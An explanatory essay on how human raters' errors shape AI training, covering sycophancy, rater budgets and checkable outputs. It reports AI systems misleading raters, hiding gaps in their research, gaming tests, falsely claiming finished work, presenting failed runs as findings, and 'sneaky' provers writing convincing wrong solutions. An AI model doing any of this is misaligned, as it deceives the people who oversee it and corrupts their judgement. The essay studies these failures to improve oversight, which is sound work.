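Whether errors in labels do lasting damage depends on whether they are random or systematic. Suppose careful raters prefer the better of two reports 90% of the time, and carelessness then flips 20% of the labels at random. The better report now wins

0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74

or 74% of the time. It is still ahead, and it stays ahead at any rate of random flipping below 50%. In the reward model, whose scores depend on the odds of winning, its lead shrinks from about 2.2 points to about 1.0. The developer can make up for the noise by buying more labels. A majority of seven noisy labels favours the better report about 92% of the time, slightly more often than one careful label does.

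Suppose the raters share a preference for polish. They compare two versions of the 40-claim report that differ in one sentence. One version keeps the confident but false causal claim, and the other says correctly but less impressively that the study found only a correlation. If raters prefer the false version 60% of the time, the reward model learns to score it about 0.4 points higher. The false version wins the majority about 75% of the time with 11 labels and about 98% of the time with 101, so collecting more labels makes the reward model more likely to learn the wrong order.

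The 60% is an invented figure, and the 95% that Sharma and colleagues measured for bare corrections suggests that it can be much worse.

The effect of this preference on training depends on what else earns points. Suppose the reward model gives 1 point for a correct claim and 1.4 points for a polished one. A polished false claim then beats a plain true one 60% of the time, as before, but a polished true claim scores higher than either. A system that can easily find the truth will learn to be polished and right. If the system can't find the truth, or can find it only with a lot of work, polish is the only way left to raise its score.

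Training can also turn a modest preference into a strong habit. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this happens for agreement with the user. To a first approximation, agreement increases if, among the answers the model already gives, the agreeing ones have the higher average score. The standard form of training raises scores while penalising the model for moving away from its earlier behaviour. If every agreeing answer scores the same amount higher than every other answer, the effect on the odds of agreeing is

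odds after = odds before × exp(k × score gap)

where k measures how hard the training pushes. Take a model that endorses a user's false belief 30% of the time and a score gap of 0.4, the result of a 60% preference among raters. With k = 1, the model endorses the belief 39% of the time. With k = 5 the figure is 76%, and with k = 10 it is 96%. Raters who were only slightly biased have produced a model that almost always agrees.

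In their computational experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that such gaps were common and changed behaviour in every configuration they considered. They also derived the smallest penalty on agreement that would stop it from increasing. A developer can apply that penalty only after recognising agreement as a problem and finding a way to detect it, so no such correction is available for cues that nobody has noticed.

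Sharma and colleagues found that some forms of sycophancy increased during Claude 2's training. But when they generated up to 32 answers from another model and kept the one that Claude 2's reward model scored highest, two forms of sycophancy decreased. The reward model also rewarded truthfulness and other qualities, and which quality has the most influence depends on the method and the available answers. The choice of reward model still mattered. On the hardest misconceptions, the researchers generated 4,096 answers from a model instructed to be sycophantic. Claude 2's reward model picked a sycophantic answer about 75% of the time, compared with about 25% for a selector that always preferred truthful answers.

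### Raters who see only part of what happened

A bias towards polish might yield to more time or better training for raters. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024), a theoretical paper by Lang, Foote and colleagues, shows that labels can mislead even when raters have no such bias. Its raters judge competently and know that they see only part of what the system did. They form a belief about the rest and rate the output by its expected value:

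G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | o) × G(s′)

Let s be what really happened and o be what the rater sees of it. G(s′) is the true value of a possible course of events s′, and B(s′ | o) is the probability the rater assigns to s′ after seeing o. With unlimited labels, a reward model learns G_obs, the average of G(s′) weighted by B(s′ | o), rather than G itself. Training then favours whatever makes raters believe that things went well.

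An example with invented numbers shows two ways this goes wrong. A rater sees a finished report but not how the system researched it. The report is worth 10 if the system read all its sources in full. If the system couldn't open three of them, the report is worth 6 if the system says so and 5 if it hides the gap. When a report mentions no gap, the rater thinks there is an 80% chance that it is complete and a 20% chance that the system is hiding one, so the rater gives it 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 5 = 9.

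If a system couldn't open the sources, raters give it a 6 when it says so and a 9 when it doesn't, so training teaches it to leave that out. The paper calls this deceptive inflation, though, as with the robot hand, the system doesn't have to intend to deceive anyone.

The other problem affects a system that did read everything. Its report is worth 10, but the rater gives it only 9 because they can't rule out a hidden gap. If the system adds a tedious appendix proving that it opened every source, the report's true value falls to 9.5, but the rating rises to 9.5 because the rater no longer has any doubt. The system learns to spend effort on reassurance that makes its work worse, which the paper calls overjustification.

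Lang and colleagues prove that, apart from special cases, when training moves a system from what is truly best to what looks best to raters, the raters overrate its work more, underrate it less, or both. Underrating good work less is harmless in itself and becomes a failure only if reassuring the raters does more harm than good.

More labels don't help here either, since the theorem already assumes an unlimited supply. Letting raters see more helps, as OpenAI's researchers found when they added depth lines to the robot-hand scene. In theory, developers could also correct for raters' beliefs if they knew what raters assume about the parts they can't see, but that is hard to find out for a large group of strangers.

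### The dispute over models that learn to mislead

This suggests that training on human approval could make a model better at convincing people that its wrong answers are right. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known attempt to test this directly. The researchers measured how well people judged a model's outputs before and after training that was not intended to make it deceptive.

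The study used two tasks. In one, a model read a story of about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. Raters could consult the story and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other, a model wrote a program, and raters had ten minutes to judge it and could run their own tests. The 35 raters for the stories were experienced readers, many of them teachers, writers or editors. The 10 raters for the programs were students who knew Python. Raters earned more money for correct verdicts.

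For the stories, the researchers trained one version of the model with a task-specific reward model, fitted to human verdicts on similar arguments, and another with a general reward model, fitted to votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. For programming, they rewarded the model when its program passed the two simplest tests for the problem, because their raters typically wrote two or three simple tests and relied on the results.

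Approval increased by 6 to 14 percentage points across the three settings, while correctness barely changed. The researchers then looked only at questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, and measured how often raters accepted the wrong answer, which is 100% minus the catch rate.

| Task and training signal | Wrong answers accepted before | After | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|
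| Stories, task-specific reward model | 41.0% | 65.1% | 24.1 |
| Stories, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% | 23.5 |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 18.3 |

Carelessness doesn't explain the rises in error. Raters used the full three minutes on the stories both before and after the model was trained, and they spent slightly longer on the programs after training. In each setting, at least 71% of raters made more mistakes after training. The trained model's arguments were more consistent and backed wrong answers with more convincing invented evidence, and its programs were harder to read. One of these programs passed every test its raters wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. A program written for the same problem before training passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the first test a rater tried.

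Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the Evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' Valid?*, set out to build on this work. When they reran the code, their trained models gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time. They traced this to the length of the stories. During training, the code cut each story to 482 tokens, less than a tenth of the average length, and gave the reward models none of the story. They had GPT-4o check the shortened stories, and it judged that 86–88% lacked enough information to answer the question.

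The model therefore usually couldn't know the right answer, and the reward model couldn't recognise it. The model could learn little except how to persuade, as with the polished claims when the truth is out of reach. In programming, the experiment's code also cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited solutions to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable programs. These flaws are less severe, and the critics doubt that they explain most of the programming result.

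The critics then ran a corrected version of the experiment with the general reward model, in which both the model and the reward model saw the whole story. This required a newer model, Llama 3.1, which can take in longer texts, and the critics also had it reason before answering. Training on the reward model's general measure of human preference raised the model's accuracy from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment accuracy had gone from about 52% to about 50%.

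Chandna and colleagues also tried the new model and prompts with the shortened stories. Accuracy stayed close to guessing, as expected, but the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy didn't return. The missing text clearly explains why the model couldn't improve. It doesn't fully explain the original pattern, though they say in their summary that the cuts and the missing stories account for all of it. The change of model or prompt must have mattered too, so the original result depended on more than the missing text.

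The corrected run covers one of the three settings and includes no human raters. A model with 72% accuracy still gets 28% of questions wrong, and nobody has measured whether people accept those wrong answers more readily than they did before training, so accuracy and the ability to mislead could increase together. The 24.1-point rise comes from the task-specific reward model. The critics did not rerun that model, but they point out that it also lacked the stories.

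Wen and colleagues replied that the flaws in the reward models were deliberate. They withheld the story from the reward model to imitate supervision by people who don't have time to read a long document to check every answer. They said that popular training software commonly cuts long inputs, and that companies with less computing power than the leading ones may well do the same. They said they had not asked the model to deceive anyone or rewarded deception as such, and they still described the result as unintended. The critics answer that the paper mentions neither the cuts nor the missing stories, and presents its methods as standard practice.

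The critics have the stronger argument about how far the result extends. A rater with three minutes can still look something up in the story, but these reward models were not given the story. The experiment shows that people can become worse at judging a model when its training rewarded persuasion and left it little chance of being right, but not that ordinary training has this effect. The 24.1 and 18.3 points are therefore not estimates of how large the effect would be in ordinary training. A report-writing system could still be in a similar position whenever it has to describe a source that it can't open and its raters won't open.

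### When approval became the target in a product

Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for approval can go wrong in practice. Their criticism concerns feedback from paid raters, which they distinguish from feedback from users. The clearest public case involves users. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions.

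OpenAI explained the failure in *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (May 2025). It had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before the release, the automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation aimed at sycophancy and released the update anyway. The user trial was bound to be weak evidence, because it measured the same kind of approval that the new signal had rewarded, so a model that had learned to please users would do well in the trial too.

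Developers can test for a specific habit like flattery once they know about it. A model might also learn the more general habit of working out what its grader wants and providing that, which researchers call reward-seeking. Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research, a safety lab, and OpenAI tested for it in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (July 2026). They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a single training run that included no safety training, and taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Versions from later in the run did what the grader wanted more often.

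The result comes from one run of one model without safety training, so it is weak evidence of how often released models behave this way. It matters for human feedback because a reward-seeking model wouldn't need to discover each of its raters' weaknesses by trial and error. If it could infer that raters never open the cited studies, it could exploit that on a topic it had never seen in training. The experiment didn't test whether models do this to human raters.

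### The errors that approval leaves behind

Even a system that never learns to mislead can end up making errors that people are bad at finding. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue this about AI systems that do safety research in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*. Much of that research depends on judgements with no clear test of success, such as what an experiment implies about a model's behaviour elsewhere, and human reviewers are often wrong about these in consistent ways. Training on reviewers' approval makes the work look right to them, so the errors that remain are mostly ones they don't notice.

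Selection alone produces this effect. Suppose a large batch of research reports contains 100 misstated figures and 100 unsupported causal claims, and raters catch 80% of the misstated figures but only 10% of the unsupported claims. If each round of training eliminates exactly the errors raters caught, the batch changes as follows.

| | Misstated figures | Causal errors | Errors raters flag | Catch rate |
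|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 100 | 90 | 45% |
| After one round | 20 | 90 | 25 | 23% |
| After two rounds | 4 | 81 | 11 | 13% |

The reports have improved, since total errors fell from 200 to 85. But flags fell much faster, from 90 to 11, so a developer who watches only the flags will overestimate the improvement by a wide margin. The raters are as skilled as before, but they catch a smaller share of the errors because nearly all the remaining ones are of the kind they always missed. This is the mild case, in which training adds no new errors. If confident causal claims also win more comparisons, training will make them more common.

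Bowkis and colleagues give further reasons to expect AI systems' errors to be harder to spot than human researchers' errors. AI systems may make mistakes that no person would make, which reviewers don't think to look for. AI systems also produce more work than people can review carefully. And because copies of one model share the same training, ten papers written by them may all contain the same hidden mistake. A reviewer who treats those papers as ten independent pieces of evidence will be far too confident.

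The argument is mostly conceptual, and people did catch the failures it cites from current models. On impossible coding tasks, for example, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished 29% of the time. The corrected story experiment is some evidence against the argument, since optimising for approval there made the model more accurate. But in that task the model could find the answers in the text.

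In most fields, later work exposes mistakes that reviewers missed. Bowkis and colleagues argue that safety research can't rely on this, because a developer might release a dangerous model before anyone finds the error. A company that commissions research reports has less at stake and can wait for some of its mistakes to be found. It can also have experts slowly check a sample of reports without relying on the raters' flags. This would reveal the remaining causal errors as long as the experts don't share the raters' blind spot.

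## Choosing raters and budgeting their time

A slow check by experts finds errors that quick ratings miss, but few developers can afford one for every output. They can spend a fixed budget on more raters, better raters or more time for each rater. The best choice depends on why the raters make mistakes.

### What a careful judgement costs

A judgement can take minutes or hours. Jain and colleagues' raters checked single sentences against the web. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), OpenAI's contractors reviewed programs that ChatGPT had written and noted the problems. In *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), trained workers and subject experts decided whether a reasonable client would accept an AI agent's attempt at a freelance project, such as a floor plan or a video. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), professionals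 compared finished work from their own occupations without knowing who or what had produced it.

| What the rater judges | Who judges | Time per judgement |
|---|---|---|
| One sentence from a chatbot's answer | Crowd workers | 2.4 minutes |
| One AI attempt at a freelance project | Trained workers and subject experts | 11.4 minutes |
| Two AI attempts at the same project | Trained workers and subject experts | 17.4 minutes |
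| A program, with a written review | Contractors with a median of five years' Python experience | About 50 minutes (median) |
| Two or more pieces of professional work | Professionals in that occupation | Over an hour |

Evaluating the freelance projects took less time than their complexity would suggest, partly because Mazeika and colleagues asked evaluators to stop after 20 minutes for a single attempt and 30 for a comparison. Many attempts also failed in obvious ways. About 18% had corrupted files, and some videos ran for eight seconds instead of eight minutes.

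Evaluators gave the same pass-or-fail verdict 94.4% of the time, but this is weak evidence of skill. The best agent succeeded on only 2.5% of projects, and two evaluators who each passed 2.5% of projects at random would agree about 95% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as the work becomes more complex, and suggest responding with more experienced evaluators and longer sessions. Anthropic reported in November 2026 that Claude Fable 5.2 succeeded on 41.3% of the projects, so obvious failures are probably rarer now.

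In GDPval, experts needed an average of 109 minutes the first time they graded a particular task. Doing the task took a professional 404 minutes on average, so checking took about a quarter as long as doing. This uses up most of the time that AI saves. GPT-5 produced its versions about 90 times faster than the professionals, and graders preferred them to the human versions 39% of the time. If a professional reviews GPT-5's attempt and redoes the task whenever the attempt falls short, the expected time is

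4.5 + 109 + (1 − 0.39) × 404 ≈ 360 minutes

which is only 1.12 times faster than working without AI. Even a model whose work always passed would make the professional only about 3.6 times faster, as long as each review took 109 minutes.

Patwardhan and colleagues expect reviews to get quicker as an expert becomes familiar with a task. A developer can therefore save money by giving one expert several outputs for the same task. But an expert who misunderstands the task will misjudge every output.

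Epoch AI, a research group, tests models on its own staff's work and grades the results by the standard it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes this as more work than most standard benchmarks, and one example suggests why. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but set their token budget so low that 22% of runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. A grader who read only the conclusion could easily have believed it.

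That study gave 11 tasks to six models (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Grading the 66 outputs once would take 120 hours if each took as long to review as a new GDPval task. Epoch AI graded newer models by hand in November, and *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six met the employee standard.

### Recruiting and paying experts

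GDPval's experts needed at least four years' experience in their occupation and a record of promotion and management. They averaged 14 years' experience, and also had to pass a video interview, a background check, a training course and a quiz. OpenAI's code reviewers came from the same pool of contractors who rated outputs for ChatGPT's training.

Patwardhan and colleagues estimate that a first review costs $86, or about $47 an hour. They based this on median US wages, not on what they paid, and they warn that such experienced people probably cost more, so developers should treat $47 as a low estimate. Mazeika and colleagues report paying freelancers an average of $41 per project, but this was for samples of existing work, not judgements.

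In GDPval, each model produced three outputs for each of 220 tasks, and three experts graded each output, which makes 1,980 comparisons per model. At one hour and $47 per comparison, grading one model would cost about $93,000, or less if an expert ranks several models' outputs in one sitting.

Expert raters often disagree. In GDPval, experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. When other experts re-rated GPT-5 outputs that had lost to a human's work, they judged GPT-5's version better in 23% of their ratings. Some of this disagreement is about taste, because the experts also considered style and format. If experts disagreed this much about whether a claim was true, many of their judgments would have to be wrong.

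### Why a vote adds less than it should

If five raters are each right 75% of the time and make their mistakes independently, the chance that at least three of them are right is

10 × 0.75³ × 0.25² + 5 × 0.75⁴ × 0.25 + 0.75⁵ ≈ 0.90

By this calculation, a majority vote should have raised rater accuracy in the study by Jain and colleagues from 75.1% to about 90%. The actual majority vote, with an average of 5.5 ratings per sentence, was only 80.6% accurate.

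One possible reason is that some sentences are harder than others. Suppose raters are right 95% of the time on half of the sentences and 55% of the time on the rest, for an average of 75%. The majority vote of five raters would then be right about 80% of the time overall. Voting helps little on the easy sentences because individual raters are rarely wrong, and little on the hard ones because each rater's judgment is close to a coin flip.

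Shared errors can produce almost the same result. Suppose a fifth of the sentences are misleading, perhaps because the top search result is wrong, and only 25% of raters judge them correctly. If raters are right 87.5% of the time on the other sentences, their average accuracy is again 75%, and a majority vote of five raters is right about 81% of the time.

With five raters, a developer can't tell these situations apart from the accuracy of the vote. But they lead to very different results with larger panels:

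| Raters per sentence | All sentences equally hard | Half the sentences hard | A fifth of the sentences misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 5 | 90% | 80% | 81% |
| 25 | Over 99% | 85% | 80% |
| 101 | Nearly 100% | 92% | 80% |

Adding raters eventually helps with hard sentences, though at great expense. With misleading sentences, a bigger panel makes the wrong verdict more likely. Xu and colleagues saw a small drop in accuracy of this kind on their sabotage-detection task.

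A developer with gold labels can find out which problem is worse by counting the sentences that all five raters get wrong. In 1,000 sentences, there would be about one if all were equally hard, nine if half were hard, and 47 if a fifth were misleading. If there are many unanimous errors, the money is better spent on different raters than on more of the same.

Some sentences were clearly harder to judge than others in the study by Jain and colleagues. On the 280 sentences where their AI rater was least confident, the human majority was right 71.3% of the time, compared with about 82% on the rest. Shared errors probably also lowered the majority's accuracy, but we can't tell from these averages by how much. The researchers also counted tied votes as "inaccurate", and a few gold labels may have been wrong, which would have lowered the score slightly.

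### When better raters or more time help more

Once the same pool of raters had gained practice, individuals scored 82.7%, higher than the earlier majority vote. Ratings in that round took about 4.6 minutes on average, including those made with AI assistance, while the earlier vote took about 13 minutes of human time per sentence. One practised rater therefore probably took less total time and was more accurate than five or six new ones, although part of the improvement in accuracy may have come from spending longer on each rating.

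Extra time helps only if raters use it and know what to look for. OpenAI's code reviewers could run the programs and consult manuals, and they declined only 4% of the tasks, but they still missed many planted bugs. McAleese and colleagues attribute this mainly to reviews with too few comments, then to gaps in knowledge, such as unfamiliarity with a Python library. More time might make reviews more thorough, but a reviewer who doesn't know that a function is unsafe may approve it no matter how long they look.

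If a rater gets 100 minutes instead of an hour for the report with 40 claims, their chance of reaching at least one of the two false claims rises from about 52% to 76%. But a rater without training in research methods will still accept the causal claim, and a second rater with the same background probably will too.

### Tired raters, hurried raters and chatbots

Raters' standards can change while they work. *Eight reports, one bar* (Schipper, 2026) describes judging eight entries in an AI safety competition, with 20 to 30 minutes allotted to each. Schipper read seven in one evening, and a script later showed that the standard had dropped by three quarters of a level during that time. This is one person's experience with eight reports, but it shows how fatigue can bias a comparison. If every rater reads the reports in the same order, later reports will seem better than they are. Shuffling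 the order for each rater prevents this, though individual scores remain noisy.

Planted errors can reveal fatigue if the developer spreads them through a session. Suppose a rater catches 50% of 30 planted errors early on and 30% of another 30 near the end. For one rater, this 20-point drop could be chance, because the margin of error on the difference is about 24 points. If ten raters show the same drop, the margin shrinks to about 8 points, and fatigue becomes a likely explanation.

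Hurried raters have similar catch and false alarm rates. Both rates are near zero for someone who approves everything, while someone who clicks at random flags sound and flawed outputs about equally often. Very short response times are also a warning sign, but long ones don't prove that a rater was careful, since the rater may have left the page open while doing something else. Paying per item makes hurrying more tempting.

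Fast raters can also dominate a dataset by submitting more ratings. To prevent this, Jain and colleagues used only each participant's first 28 ratings, which kept roughly half of the about 20,000 submitted. A developer can avoid paying for unused ratings by setting a similar limit before the work starts.

Raters who hand the task to a chatbot are harder to catch, because their accuracy may go up. A rater who copied the researchers' AI on the sentences in the study by Jain and colleagues would have scored about 13 points higher than the average person working alone. A developer who keeps only the raters who score best on known-answer items could end up selecting for people who use chatbots.

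The developer is paying raters for a judgement that is independent of AI. If three raters on a panel of five copy the same chatbot, the majority verdict will always be the chatbot's.

The clearest sign that a rater is relying on a chatbot is that the rater repeats its mistakes. Among the sentences the AI was least confident about, unassisted raters in a later round of the same study gave the correct verdict on 61.5% of those the AI got wrong. A rater who copied the AI would get almost none of these right. The developer can't know which chatbot a rater uses, but can compare the rater's errors with those of several popular ones. A close match is a reason to look further, for instance by asking the rater to explain a verdict in a live interview, but it isn't proof, because the same web page can mislead both people and models.

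### Modelling unreliable raters

A developer can also accept that some raters are unreliable and correct for it afterwards. The Dawid–Skene model, from 1979, estimates each rater's error rates without any gold labels. It starts with the majority verdicts, measures how often each rater departs from them, recalculates the verdicts with more weight on the raters who seem reliable, and repeats these steps until the results settle. For a rater who is right with probability p on both sound and flawed outputs, the best weight is

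log(p / (1 − p))

A rater who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.2, and one who is right 60% of the time gets 0.4, so the better rater outvotes five of the weaker ones.

These weights are correct only if raters make their mistakes independently. If most of them believe the false causal claim, the model treats their verdict as the truth and lowers the weight of the one rater who noticed the problem. A few gold labels on similar claims would reveal the mistake.

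*Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*, a workshop paper, applies a similar idea to the reward model. It proposes adjusting the Bradley–Terry formula to account for how well a rater's choice is likely to match what the rater values. A rater who values accuracy may lack the knowledge to recognise it and choose the less accurate answer, which the ordinary formula treats as a sincere preference. In a test where raters were likely to be unreliable, the adjusted models gave more weight to factual accuracy than existing methods did.

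The simplest adjustment of this kind multiplies the score gap by a reliability factor β:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(rA − rB)))

This is the ordinary formula when β is 1. When β is 0, the rater is equally likely to choose either option, so the reward model learns nothing from the choice.

Suppose raters compare a report that contains the false causal claim with a corrected version. Half have read the study, and 90% of them prefer the corrected version. The other half haven't, and 60% of them prefer the false version because it sounds more impressive. If the reward model treats all the labels alike, it scores the corrected version about 0.6 points higher. If it uses a β of 0.1 for the raters who haven't read the study, the lead grows to about 2.0 points, close to the 2.2 it would be with only the informed raters' labels.

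This works only because some of the raters were informed. If none of them had read the study, the ordinary formula would put the false version ahead by 0.4 points, and a β of 0.1 would put it ahead by 4. The adjusted formula assumes that the raters choose mostly at random, so even a 60% majority implies a very large difference in quality. A reliability factor can correct for noise but not for a shared preference for impressive claims. The developer therefore needs at least some reliable labels and has to know which ones they are.

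### A budget for 1,000 reports

Suppose a developer has 1,000 reports of 40 claims each. In 300 of them, one claim misstates a figure and another wrongly asserts a cause, so 600 of the 40,000 claims are false. Checking a claim takes five minutes. Crowd workers earn $15 an hour, recognise 80% of the misstated figures and 10% of the false causal claims, and wrongly flag 2% of true claims. Experts earn $50 an hour, recognise 90% of the misstated figures and 80% of the false causal claims, and wrongly flag 1% of true claims. The experts' wage is close to GDPval's estimate, and the other numbers are invented.

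Having experts check everything would take 3,333 hours and cost about $167,000. They would catch 510 of the 600 false claims. With $50,000, the developer could instead choose one of these plans:

| Plan | Claims checked per report | Misstated figures caught (of 300) | False causal claims caught (of 300) | True claims flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five crowd workers vote on each claim checked | 8 | 57 | 1 | 1 |
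| One crowd worker checks each claim | 40 | 240 | 30 | 788 |
| One expert checks a random sample | 12 | 81 | 72 | 118 |

Voting catches the fewest errors, even though the calculation favors it by assuming that crowd workers err independently. It nearly eliminates false alarms, but it leaves 32 claims in every report unchecked. Having one crowd worker check each claim catches the most errors, but about three quarters of the flags are false alarms.

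Experts can recheck all 1,058 of those flags in 88 hours for only about $4,400. If the experts' mistakes are unrelated to the crowd workers', this leaves 240 correctly identified errors and about eight false alarms.

The developer should also plant errors to measure the crowd workers' catch rates. By the sample-size formula, 62 misstated figures and 35 false causal claims are enough to measure each rate to within 10 points. If an expert needs 15 minutes to write and check each error, this adds about $1,300, including the crowd workers' time, and brings the total to about $55,700, or $56 per report.

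This plan still misses 276 of the 300 false causal claims. The planted errors would show the developer that crowd workers catch only about one in ten of these, which the flags alone wouldn't reveal. Rechecking more flags or adding more crowd workers would help little. If each report makes four causal claims and someone has marked them, experts can check all 4,000 for about $16,700 and catch 240 of the false ones. The developer would then spend about $72,000 in total to catch 456 of the 600 errors, compared with $167,000 to catch 510.

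## Breaking a judgement into parts a person can check

Experts can check four causal claims much faster than a whole 40-claim report if someone has picked those claims out for them. Several methods extend this idea by replacing one hard question, such as whether a report is sound, with easier ones and then combining the answers.

Suppose a report makes 40 claims, two of them false, and a rater who reads the whole report notices a problem 30% of the time. Another rater checks each claim separately, catching 70% of false claims and wrongly flagging 5% of true ones. This rater misses both false claims 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% of the time, and so finds at least one 91% of the time, which is enough to reject the report. Correcting the report requires finding both, which happens only 49% of the time. The rater also wrongly flags about two of the 38 true claims.

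False flags add up when a developer combines the verdicts. If a single flag is enough to fail a report, a report with 40 true claims fails 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or about 87% of the time. A second rater can prevent most of these failures by rechecking only the flagged claims. With the same rates and independent mistakes, a sound report would fail about 10% of the time. The chance of finding at least one false claim in a flawed report would drop from 91% to 74%, still more than twice the chance when a rater reads the whole report.

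### Checking claim by claim

Jain and colleagues trained their AI fact-checker to follow a procedure that a person could also use. The fact-checker splits a sentence into its factual claims, searches the web for evidence on each, selects quotes, reasons from the quotes to a verdict on each claim, and then rates the sentence as a whole. For that last step, *DeepFact* labels the whole sentence inconclusive or contradicted if any part of it is.

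Splitting a text too finely removes context. A person can't check "The effect was larger in older patients" without knowing which effect it refers to. *DeepFact* therefore keeps each sentence whole and gives the checker the full report. The paper compares this approach with four older automated checkers, which mostly match short claims against search results. The older checkers judged 52.5–58.5% of the claims correctly. Roughly 59% of the claims were supported, so a program that called every claim supported would have done at least as well. The new checker judged 83.4% correctly with the same underlying model. It also searched more widely and examined documents in more detail, so context explains only part of the gain.

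A checker also has to find the right evidence for each claim. Reports don't repeat a citation in every sentence, so a checker that looks only at cited sentences skips many claims. *DEER* (2025), a test for AI-written expert reports, traces an uncited claim back to sources cited earlier in the report. Even then, a report can accurately repeat a study that is outdated or disputed. The false causal claim in the 40-claim report, for instance, might match its source if the study's abstract overstates the result.

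Claim-by-claim checking is also hard for experts. The specialists in the *DeepFact* study checked 40 claims per report, on research questions they had proposed in their own fields. They judged only 60.8% of the hidden test claims correctly, even though they knew the tests were there and had to pass them to receive full pay. Since 120 of these 143 claims were planted errors, the specialists must have caught between 53% and 73% of the errors, depending on how many of the true claims they misjudged. The 70% catch rate in the example is therefore optimistic, and so is the five minutes per claim, because a single difficult claim can take hours.

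The experts did much better when they could revise their verdicts. Over three further rounds, they looked again at claims where an AI checker disagreed with the recorded verdict, and kept whichever verdict had the better evidence. Accuracy rose to 90.9%, and these rounds took about a third of the total expert time. Part of the gain may have come simply from looking at the disputed claims again.

When AI does the first check, disagreement between AI judges can also show which claims experts should review first. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), experts reviewed 100 claims that an automated checker had accepted. Five were wrong, all in small ways, such as a heart-rate threshold of 175 beats per minute instead of 170. Claims that a second AI judge had disputed were wrong 27.3% of the time, compared with 2.2% for randomly chosen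 claims. Five errors are too few to measure this difference precisely, but it is large enough that starting with the disputed claims is sensible.

### Summarising summaries

Judging a summary of a novel normally means reading the novel. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, found a way for raters at OpenAI to avoid this. A program cut each book into passages, and a version of GPT-3 summarised each passage. The program then joined neighbouring summaries, typically 10 to 13 at a time, for the model to summarise again. This continued until one summary covered the whole book.

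At every level, raters compared summaries only with the text the model had just summarised. For the final summary, that text was a set of summaries, so the rater didn't have to read the book. Wu and colleagues estimated that collecting the same feedback from people who read whole books would have cost over 50 times as much per label.

Two people read each of 40 popular books and rated the summaries. More than 5% of the best model's summaries scored six out of seven, and more than 15% scored five, but on average the model's summaries were still much worse than those written by people. Whole-book summaries also scored lower than summaries at any single level, because errors accumulate. If each of three levels loses or distorts 10% of the important points, only about 73% reach the final summary intact, even though a rater would find every summary 90% faithful when comparing it with its immediate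 input.

Some errors are invisible at every level. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the heroine's hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that he wants to dance, but the model saw only the passage and wrote that he had asked for "her hand in marriage". A rater who sees only that passage has no reason to object. Information can also be lost without anyone making a mistake. Small signs of growing resentment may each be too minor for a chapter summary, even if resentment is a major theme of the book.

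Models can now read a whole book at once, so they no longer need this procedure, but a rater with limited time still might. It also lets a rater who doubts a fact in the final summary trace it down through the levels to the original passage. A research report could similarly let a rater trace its conclusion to a section, and from there to a quote in the source.

### Marking each step

Mathematical solutions are easier to divide because each step follows from earlier ones. A rater reads the steps in order, marks each one right or wrong, and can stop at the first mistake, because any later step that depends on it is unreliable.

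If a ten-step solution goes wrong at step seven, marking only the final answer penalises the six correct steps along with the mistake. If a second mistake cancels the first, the final answer is right and the faulty solution gets full marks. Marking each step avoids both problems but can require ten judgements instead of one. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes step-by-step human marking in earlier work on mathematics as expensive.

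A developer who averages the marks can miss a bad step. If nine steps score 0.95 and one scores 0.1, the average is about 0.87, which makes a wrong solution look good. The lowest score is a better warning. Kirchner and colleagues saw this pattern when they trained a model to write convincing wrong solutions. GPT-4 rated short portions of each solution, and over successive rounds of training the average rating rose while the lowest stayed very low. The later solutions were mostly sound, with a single flaw that a reader could easily miss.

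### Training a model to write checkable solutions

The wrong solutions were part of an attempt to make a model's work easier to check. When Kirchner and colleagues rewarded a model only for correct answers to school maths problems, its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible, though the answers were usually right. Contractors who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate.

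The remedy was a prover-verifier game, in which a large model (the prover) writes solutions and a much smaller one (the verifier) judges them. Each round has two stages:

1. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using problems with known answers.
2. The prover practises two roles. In the helpful role, it earns reward for correct solutions that convince the verifier. In the "sneaky" role, it earns reward for incorrect ones that do.

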